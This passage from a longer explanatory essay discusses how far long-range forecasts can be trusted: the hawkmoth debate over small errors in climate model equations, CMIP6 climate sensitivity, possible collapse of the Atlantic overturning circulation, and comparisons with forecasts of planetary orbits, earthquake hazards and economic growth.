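| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

Frigg and colleagues did the same with a cloud of 1,024 nearly identical starting values. The forecast cloud and the true one overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, when the forecaster gave high odds to values that didn't occur and almost none to those that did. They repeated this for 2,048 starting clouds. After eight weeks, the forecaster's odds roughly matched the true ones in only about a quarter of cases and were as wrong as in the first example in almost half.

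They then imagined a casino that sold bets on the pond at odds taken from the forecaster's four-week probabilities, which look nearly right. Nine gamblers followed simple rules, such as always betting a tenth of their money on events with a probability between one in sixteen and one in eight. None of them knew more than the casino, but seven multiplied their money at least tenfold within 2,500 rounds. In repeats with the 2,048 starting clouds, every casino started with £1 million and went bankrupt within 40 rounds. A casino that never treated any event as less than 20% likely stayed in business, but its odds no longer corresponded to probabilities, because the chances they implied for an event and its opposite could add up to more than one.

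### The replies

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) replied to the hawkmoth paper in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, whose title mocks a phrase from it. In a companion paper, *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, they treat the pond case as an argument by analogy and look for differences between the pond and the models it is supposed to discredit.

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017), the most detailed reply, addresses the mathematics. Frigg and colleagues had cited theorems about structural stability to extend their claim beyond their fish example. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar set of equations produces the same overall pattern of behaviour, apart from stretching and bending. The theorems show that many systems lack this property.

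Nabergall and colleagues point out that a system can lack structural stability because just one nearly identical system behaves in a qualitatively different way. Structural stability concerns the overall pattern of a system's trajectories, so we can't infer from its absence how large a forecast error will be, how soon it will appear or how likely it is. Astronomers predict the planets very well with models of the solar system that lack it. The usual definition doesn't apply to the logistic map, because it requires that a system can run backwards, and a pond at 0.84 could have been at either 0.3 or 0.7 the week before.

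They also object to the test of closeness, because any formula, multiplied by a small enough number, can be added to the logistic map without changing one week's result by more than 0.005. Some of the resulting rules will diverge quickly and others will stay close forever, so one example can't show what is typical.

This part of the reply is less convincing for the pond. The difference of 0.02*y*(1 − *y*) is never more than 0.005, but errors in the logistic map double each week on average, so an error of that size grows to cover more than half the range in about seven weeks. Most errors of that size in the formula would have a similar effect. But a forecaster who knew that the formula might be off by 0.005 could add a random error of that size every week. By week eight the forecast would be spread over most of the range, so it would be uninformative but would no longer place high confidence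 in wrong values.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that these criticisms fail. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, surveys the dispute and finds less disagreement than the titles suggest, because both sides accept that small errors in the equations sometimes matter a lot. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, ECMWF's model forecast a landfall near New York a week or more ahead, while the main American model forecast that the storm would head out to sea. The two sides disagree about how common such cases are and what each side has to prove. Lam thinks that requiring a proof of structural stability is too strict, since this would rule out most climate models. It is more reasonable to ask whether a particular forecast still holds when the model is changed.

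### Wrong details, similar averages

The pond forecast that fails is a prediction of Lorenz's first kind, because it starts from a nearly known state and follows it for eight weeks. When Frigg and colleagues extended the calculation to 16 and 32 weeks, the two distributions looked alike again. Both had spread out into the long-run odds, which a climate forecast tries to predict. Frigg and colleagues answer that similar equations need not have similar long-run odds in general, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-run odds. Both points are correct, but they leave open how much the odds change in systems more like the climate.

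Orrell (2003), in *Model error and predictability over different time scales*, tested this on a toy system by Lorenz with 8 slow variables and 32 fast ones. He built two models of the slow variables. One replaced the fast variables with a constant. The other replaced them with a straight-line formula, which nearly halved the error in the rates of change. As he varied the forcing, both models often got the type of behaviour wrong and settled into regular cycles where the true system was chaotic. Yet the average and the variance changed fairly smoothly with the forcing.

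Part of the reason is a kind of conservation law. In the model with a constant, the terms that move energy between variables cancel when summed over all the variables, so the average of *x*² must equal the forcing times the average of *x*. With a forcing of 10 and an average *x* of 2, the average of *x*² is 20 and the variance is 20 − 4 = 16, whatever path the system follows. Conservation of energy restricts the Earth's average temperature in a similar way. A model can put every storm in the wrong place and still get roughly the right warming if its *λ*, the extra heat lost to space per degree, is about right.

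The hawkmoth argument is therefore weak against forecasts of global warming and much stronger against forecasts of London's summer rain. Rainfall over one city depends on where the winds steer storms, which no conservation law determines, and models share errors in simulating this. Nabergall and colleagues themselves say that the best models can't yet make some of the projections that policy needs, and that regional projections are particularly difficult. They attribute this to coarse grids and poorly understood processes rather than to undetectably small errors, and researchers can investigate those causes one at a time.

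### Models that warm too fast

Modellers have since caught a large error of this ordinary kind. For the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), which supplied simulations for the IPCC's 2021 report, groups around the world ran their newest models under the same conditions. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues calculated the climate sensitivity of 27 of these models, meaning the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. It ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and ten models exceeded 4.5 °C, which almost none in the previous generation had done. Sensitivity rose mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thinned out more with warming than in the earlier models, which let in more sunlight.

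Two kinds of evidence counted against the hottest models. Many simulated faster warming since about 1980 than the Earth experienced. One American model with a sensitivity above 5 °C also simulated roughly twice as much cooling during the last ice age as geological evidence indicates.

The IPCC therefore combined the models with observed warming and separate evidence about sensitivity, which reduced the influence of the hottest models. Before that, it had largely used a plain average. In the bell-curve weighting that UKCP09 used, a model that misses the observed trend by three standard deviations gets about 1% of the weight of one that matches it exactly. In 2022 Hausfather and others warned in *Nature* that many studies of local impacts still used the plain average and so overstated the warming.

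Weighting models by recent trends can penalise hot models for missing a temporary swing they weren't meant to predict. The eastern tropical Pacific failed to warm as models projected, which probably held back global warming through its effect on clouds, and this may have been such a swing. Faster warming since 2012 may also make some hot models look less wrong. The ice-age test doesn't depend on recent trends, though geologists' estimates of past temperatures have their own errors.

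### Narrowing the sensitivity

A 1979 report to the US National Academy of Sciences put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and that remained the usual range for decades. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The narrower range came mostly from combining three kinds of evidence: measurements and theory of how clouds and water vapour respond to warming, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. It didn't come from better models, since estimates from the new models varied more than those from the old ones.

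Combining different kinds of evidence narrows the estimate of climate sensitivity because independent errors partly cancel. If each kind gives a *λ* of 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, one alone gives a one-standard-deviation range of 0.9 to 1.7. Dividing the 3.9 watts from doubled carbon dioxide by those values gives a sensitivity of 2.3 to 4.3 °C. Three independent estimates have a combined standard deviation of 0.4/√3, or 0.23, and the sensitivity range narrows to about 2.5–3.6 °C.

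The upper end shrinks more than the lower because a small *λ* has a large effect on the result, which is also why high sensitivities have been hard to rule out.

The gain is real only if the errors are independent, and some are not, because cloud behaviour affects the interpretation of all three kinds of evidence. Hansen, who favours 4–5 °C, argues that the IPCC underestimated both the coldness of the last ice age and the cooling effect of pollution. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported evidence against the low end, because models with a sensitivity below about 2.9 °C failed to reproduce the growth in the Earth's energy surplus that satellites have measured since 2001.

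This evidence answers part of the objection that nobody has examined the die. Scientists have estimated its overall loading in several ways that don't rely on any one model, and the estimates agree to within about a factor of two.

### Jumps in the past

The conservation argument works when the climate responds smoothly, but chemical traces of past temperatures in Greenland's ice show that it has not always done so. During the last ice age, Greenland warmed about 25 times, typically by 5–16 °C within a few decades, and then cooled again over centuries. Nobody has found a change in the Sun or greenhouse gases sudden enough to explain these jumps. The jumps resemble the switches in Lorenz's almost intransitive systems.

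The leading explanation for the jumps involves the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Today the flow is about 17 million cubic metres per second and helps keep north-western Europe mild. The jumps show that the climate system can switch, but they took place when there were huge ice sheets on North America and Europe and far more sea ice, so they are not a measure of how likely a switch is now.

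### An ocean with two states

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel used a model of two boxes of water to explain how such a circulation could have two states. One box is warm and salty, like the tropics, and the other is cold and fresh, like the far north. The cold makes the northern water denser, which drives the flow, but its freshness makes it lighter, which opposes the flow.

Suppose that the temperature difference alone would drive a flow of 20 units, and that the difference in salt reduces it by *s*, so the flow is *q* = 20 − *s*. Rain and meltwater, *f*, keep building up the salt difference, and the flow keeps mixing it away. The two balance when *q* × *s* = *f*. Solving these equations gives a steady flow of *q* = 10 + √(100 − *f*):

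| Fresh water, *f* | Flow, *q* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 96 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 |
| more than 100 | no such state |

The first 64 units of fresh water reduce the flow from 20 to 16, and the next 32 reduce it to 12. Just beyond 100 units, the northward flow can't sustain itself, because a weaker current brings less salt and so weakens further. The system ends in a weak reversed flow of about 4 units. If the fresh water is then cut back to 64, the flow stays reversed, at 2.8, instead of returning to 16. At any value between 0 and 100, both states are possible, and which one the system is in depends on its history, as with the frozen and warm worlds of the Planet Simulator.

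The box model also suggests that larger and longer-lasting fluctuations in the flow are a warning that the threshold is near. A small disturbance to the flow dies away at a rate proportional to √(100 − *f*), so it lasts ten times as long at *f* = 99 as at *f* = 0. Random weather keeps disturbing the flow, and near the threshold the disturbances accumulate because they fade so slowly.

### Dating a collapse

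In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen used this sign to forecast when the circulation would collapse. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. The fluctuations in these temperatures had grown larger and more persistent. By extrapolating this change, they estimated a collapse around 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

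The calculation assumes that the temperature of one patch of ocean tracks the circulation, that a simple equation like the two-box one describes the approach to the threshold, and that the forcing grows steadily. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested such assumptions in 2024 and found that other reasonable choices of data and method gave estimated dates from 2050 to 8065. Changes in how ships measured sea temperature can also alter the size of the recorded fluctuations. The 95% range of 2025–2095 is therefore valid only if the Ditlevsens' model is right. Frigg and colleagues found the same weakness in UKCP09.

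The circulation can collapse in full climate models too. In 2024 René van Westen and colleagues at Utrecht University slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic in one such model, and the circulation shut down after about 1,750 simulated years. So the threshold isn't just a product of Stommel's two-box model, although the experiment added far more fresh water than Greenland now loses. Models with similar ocean mixing also differ in whether the circulation collapses in a warming world, which Nabergall and colleagues give as an example of sensitivity to model structure.

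Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree, partly because they define a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation differently. Jonathan Baker and colleagues ran 34 models with extreme greenhouse gas increases or large amounts of added fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at runs that continued beyond 2100 and found that the deep, northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. Drijfhout's group counted a weak, shallow remnant as a shutdown, while Baker's counted it as survival. Drijfhout's definition is more relevant to Europe, which depends on the heat the circulation carries north.

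The percentages are proportions of runs from a small set of models. The models share errors, and most of them leave out meltwater from Greenland, so the percentages aren't probabilities for the real ocean. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. Much of the newer evidence concerns the period after that, although Drijfhout's group thinks the point of no return could come within decades.

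In 2025, van Westen and Michiel Baatsen modelled winters after a collapse in a world about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In their model, London had a day of around −20 °C about once a decade. The simplified model behind most of the UKCP09 runs had no ocean currents, so no setting of its 31 parameters could have produced such a winter.

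## Long-range forecasts of other systems: planets, earthquakes and economic growth

Climate scientists give odds for a future whose path they can't calculate. Astronomers do the same for the orbits of the planets, seismologists for earthquakes and economists for growth. The reasons for trusting the odds differ greatly among the three fields.

### Planets: a known law and an unknowable path

Physicists know the law of gravity almost exactly, and few other forces act on the planets. Yet in 1989 Jacques Laskar, an astronomer at the Paris Observatory, showed that the inner Solar System is chaotic. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) explains that an error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 m in the Earth's position becomes 150 m after 10 million years. After 100 million years it has grown tenfold ten times, to 150 million km, the distance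 from the Earth to the Sun.

Measuring the position ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 10 million years. Even with a perfect measurement, rounding errors would limit a computer simulation. Two runs that differ only in how the computer rounds its numbers drift apart within about 100 million years (Hippke 2026, *Mean-element Parareal*).

In 2009 Laskar and his colleague Mickael Gastineau estimated the odds with an ensemble of 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, about as long as the Sun will last in its present form. Each simulation took nearly four months of computing, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), by their institute, IMCCE. The size of Mercury's starting orbit differed by 0.38 mm between neighbouring runs and by 0.95 m across the whole set, according to *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015), so all the starting orbits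 fitted the observations.

In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became much more elongated. Eccentricity measures this elongation, and is 0 for a circle and about 0.2 for Mercury today. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.39 times the Earth's. At an eccentricity of 0.85, its farthest point would be 0.39 × 1.85 = 0.72 times the Earth's distance, which is where Venus orbits.

Only some of the stretched orbits ended in a collision within the 5 billion years. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts 16 collisions in the 2,501 runs, nine of them between Mercury and Venus, and gives a 98% range of 0.36–1.13% for the true probability of a collision. In one run the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.3 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations of that case, and Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them.

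### How far the 1% can be trusted

Later ensembles mostly agree with this figure. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) combined four sets of simulations into one of 9,601 runs. Mercury's orbit has about a 0.1% chance of becoming unstable within 3 billion years and about a 1% chance within 5 billion. Leaving out the Moon and Pluto made no detectable difference.

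The estimated odds that the planets' orbits become unstable can depend on the numerical method. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* reported odds that varied in this way, and called the results statistically inconclusive. A computer moves the planets forward in small jumps of time, and Rein, Brown and Kanda (2025), in *On the Statistical Convergence of N-body Simulations of the Solar System*, tried jumps of 3 to 60 days in 1,200 runs. About 1% of runs became unstable with jumps under 6.5 days, and about 2% with jumps of 6.5 to 32 days. That difference is weak evidence, because only about 300 runs used the shortest jumps, and 1% of those is about three runs. With jumps over 32 days, the orbits became unstable far more often and much earlier.

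No single run in these sets gives the true path of the planets, but the sets with short jumps agree on the statistics. Checking that the runs conserve energy isn't enough to confirm those statistics. Further runs with jumps of 96 days typically kept the total energy right to within one part in a million, but jumps that long give the wrong odds.

A small error in the law of gravity would matter far more than a small error in the planets' starting positions. Mercury's orbit turns by about 5.58 seconds of arc a year, and Jupiter's by 4.25. If the two rates came to match, Jupiter's pulls would add up and stretch Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory of gravity supplies 0.43 of Mercury's 5.58. Without that contribution the rates are closer together, and Laskar puts the chance of a collision at 60%, compared with 1% when it is included. Frigg and colleagues used Mercury's orbit as an analogy for the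 errors that climate models share. Laskar's figures strongly support their argument, because an ensemble of 2,501 Newtonian runs would have given precise odds that were 60 times too high.

The forecast must also account for outside influences such as passing stars, though most simulations treat the Solar System as isolated. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) estimate a 5% chance of a very strong encounter in the next 5 billion years. About 11% of their simulations with such an encounter lost a planet, so the overall chance of losing a planet this way is about 0.6% (0.05 × 0.113). Passing stars raise the odds of losing a planet by 50–80% and are the most likely cause of instability for the next 4 billion years or more.

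Adding this 0.6% to the usual 0.8–1% gives about 1.5%, or about 15 in 1,000. But only five of Kaib and Raymond's 1,000 runs with an ordinary mix of passing stars lost a planet. Chance would rarely produce so few, so the sum may be too high.

Nobody can check these odds by counting outcomes. The Solar System has survived for 4.5 billion years, but it would probably have done so with either a 1% or a 5% risk, since the chance of survival would be 99% or 95%. Confidence in the forecast comes almost entirely from the law of gravity and the agreement between different ways of calculating its effects.

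### Earthquakes: a pattern without a calculable law

Seismologists can't predict the date, place and size of a particular earthquake, but the number of earthquakes of each size follows a simple pattern. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter, of the California Institute of Technology, described it in the 1940s:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

*N* is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude *M* or more. The number *a* measures how active a region is, and *b* is usually close to 1, so each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. In a region with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, and with earthquakes that occur independently, the relation gives:

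| Magnitude at least | Average number per year | Average gap | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 year | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 10 years | 99% |
| 7 | 0.01 | 100 years | 39% |
| 8 | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 5% |

Seismologists estimate these odds by counting past earthquakes, not by calculating the forces on each fault. Counting works well for common earthquakes, but estimates for rare ones are sensitive to *b*. Fifty years of records in this region would contain about 50 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, so the standard error of *b* would be about 1/√50, or 0.14. If *b* is 0.86, a magnitude 8 occurs about every 380 years on average, and if it is 1.14, about every 2,600 years. The estimate also assumes that the region's faults are long enough to produce a magnitude 8.

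### The dispute over hazard maps

Engineers need to know the odds of strong shaking at a particular place, so seismologists combine estimates of the location, frequency and size of future earthquakes with formulas for how shaking weakens with distance. The resulting hazard map might give each place a level of shaking, set so that 5% of places should exceed their level within 50 years.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) began a long argument about these maps, after several disasters had struck places with low ratings. According to Stein and Friedrich (2014), a 2001 map gave a low hazard to the fault that caused the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which killed more than 100,000 people. The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, shook the ground much harder than the hazard map there predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein and Friedrich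 complain that governments base costly decisions on maps that nobody has objectively tested.

In *Bad Maps or Bad Luck*, the seismologist Seth Stein asks whether such misses come from flawed methods or from rare events that shouldn't count against a map. The 2021 heat wave raised the same question. Shaking that a place should have less than once in 10,000 years has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring there in 50 years, but among 200 widely separated cities, about one should have it in that time. A single miss chosen after a disaster is therefore weak evidence against a map.

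Japan's record is harder to explain as luck. Every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people, including the magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, struck a zone of low mapped hazard, according to EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*. Selecting earthquakes by death toll, regardless of whether the map missed them, makes this a fairer test, although deaths may be more likely in low-rated zones if people there build less strongly.

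Innovations-report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps* describes a more systematic test. On the most common measure, a map that assigned the same hazard to all of Japan did better than the published hazard maps, and so did a map with the hazards shuffled at random. That measure counts only the total number of places where shaking exceeds the mapped level. If 5 towns in 100 should exceed their mapped shaking and 5 do, a uniform map passes, but it doesn't help anyone decide which towns need stronger buildings. The published maps did better on a measure that compares predicted and actual shaking place by place.

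Even critics of the maps, Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2014), say in *How Well Do Earthquake Hazard Maps Work* that in many cases they do reasonably well. Some apparent errors come from the tests rather than the maps. In 2024 seismologists found that maps from several countries had appeared to predict too much shaking because of the equations used to compare them with shaking records.

Seismologists usually revise a hazard map after an unexpected earthquake, as Japan did after 2011 by raising the estimated hazard along both coasts. Statisticians similarly added the 2021 heat wave to the data for their curve. Only later earthquakes can test a revised map, because it already accounts for the one that prompted the revision.

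### Economic growth: odds from opinion and history

Economists have no equivalent of the law of gravity, and no conservation law ties an economy's output to a particular level. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated the odds of different growth rates in two ways. They asked 16 economic experts for forecasts, according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*, and compared the answers with the results of a statistical method based on past growth. Their main estimate is that world output per person will grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

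Compounded over 90 years, that uncertainty becomes very large:

| Average growth per year | Distance from the central estimate | Output per person in 2100 (2010 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1% | −2σ | 0.9 |
| 1.0% | −1σ | 2.4 |
| 2.1% | 0 | 6.5 |
| 3.2% | +1σ | 17 |
| 4.3% | +2σ | 44 |

Assuming a bell curve, the 95% range would run from a world slightly poorer than in 2010 to one 44 times richer. Christensen and colleagues say this is substantially more uncertainty than existing forecasts implied.

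Later work has not narrowed the range much. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, fitted one model to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Pooling the countries gave tighter ranges than treating each separately, but they still describe the uncertainty over 100 years as "very wide". *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses newer projections that cover about 300 years and give joint probabilities for growth, population and emissions. These projections replaced five fixed scenarios, which critics said didn't span the true uncertainty.

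Revising a single input can also change an economic forecast substantially. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) ran the same economic model with the United Nations' 2017 and 2024 population projections. The newer projections lowered forecast world output in 2100 by 10% and cut China's share of it from 25.6% to 14.9%.

Economists have few outcomes to check such forecasts against. Only 16 of the 90 years that Christensen and colleagues forecast have passed. Lunsford and West (2023) evaluated forecast ranges for up to 50 years ahead in 23 mostly developed countries, but a century of data contains only two separate 50-year periods for each country. The countries' outcomes aren't independent either, since the world wars and the Depression affected most of them at once.

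### Why a longer horizon isn't enough

The world has about 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year. If they occur independently, the yearly count typically varies by about √15, or roughly 4, which is 26% of the average. Over a decade the expected count is 150, and the typical variation is about 12, or 8%. The forecast therefore has a smaller percentage error over a longer period, just as the average of many die rolls is easier to predict than the average of a few.

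Growth would behave in the same way if each year were a roll of one unchanging die. If yearly growth varied by 2 percentage points, the average over 90 years would vary by only 2/√90, or 0.2 points. Christensen and colleagues' figure of 1.1 is about five times as large, so most of their uncertainty is about how the die is loaded. Averaging does not remove that uncertainty, and its effect on the level of output grows with time. If the underlying growth rate is uncertain by 1.1 points, output is uncertain by about 11% after ten years and by a factor of 2.7 after 90.

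Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, allow for slow changes in average growth when they calculate ranges for up to 75 years ahead. But they still have to assume that the statistics of those changes stay stable, and past data can't show whether that will be true over the next 75 years.

Forecasts for the planets also become less certain with time. The probability that all eight will still be in orbit is about 99.9% at 3 billion years and 99% at 5 billion, ignoring passing stars. Chance departures in global temperature stay limited because a warmer Earth loses more heat, but those in economic output can keep growing.

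### Four conditions compared

| | Known law | Known outside influence | Many independent outcomes | Stable odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits | Almost exactly | Mostly, but passing stars only as a rate | No | No, the risk rises with time |
| Worldwide earthquake rates | No, only a pattern in the counts | Yes, the slow motion of the plates | Yes, except for the largest | Apparently |
| Growth over a century | No | No | Very few | Unknown |
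| Global temperature | In outline, with *λ* uncertain | Given a path of emissions | Few | No, but physics gives the shift |

A forecaster doesn't need all four to give useful odds. Astronomers have no outcomes to count, and the odds change over time, but they can calculate the change from the law of gravity. Seismologists can't calculate the odds from a law, but they can count thousands of earthquakes, which seem to occur at a steady rate. Economists forecasting a century ahead have neither a law nor enough outcomes, which is why their ranges are so wide.

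Forecasts of global warming rely mainly on the astronomers' method of calculating from a physical law. The law is less exact for climate than for planets, but some past warming projections have been checked against what happened, while the long-range planetary forecasts have not. Those checks are valuable because calculations from a law can have large errors, as the Newtonian simulations would have had. No conservation law determines London's summer rain, so forecasts of it are more like an earthquake hazard map.

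Climate forecasts also depend on economic growth, because growth affects emissions. A world 17 times richer per person would emit about seven times as much as one 2.4 times richer, if the two had the same population and their emissions per unit of output fell equally fast. Richer countries may cut emissions faster, so the real difference could be much smaller. Christensen and colleagues conclude that their wider range of possible growth makes extreme climate change more likely than people had assumed. A projection for a single emissions path avoids this uncertainty, but an estimate of the odds of a particular temperature in 2100 has to include it.
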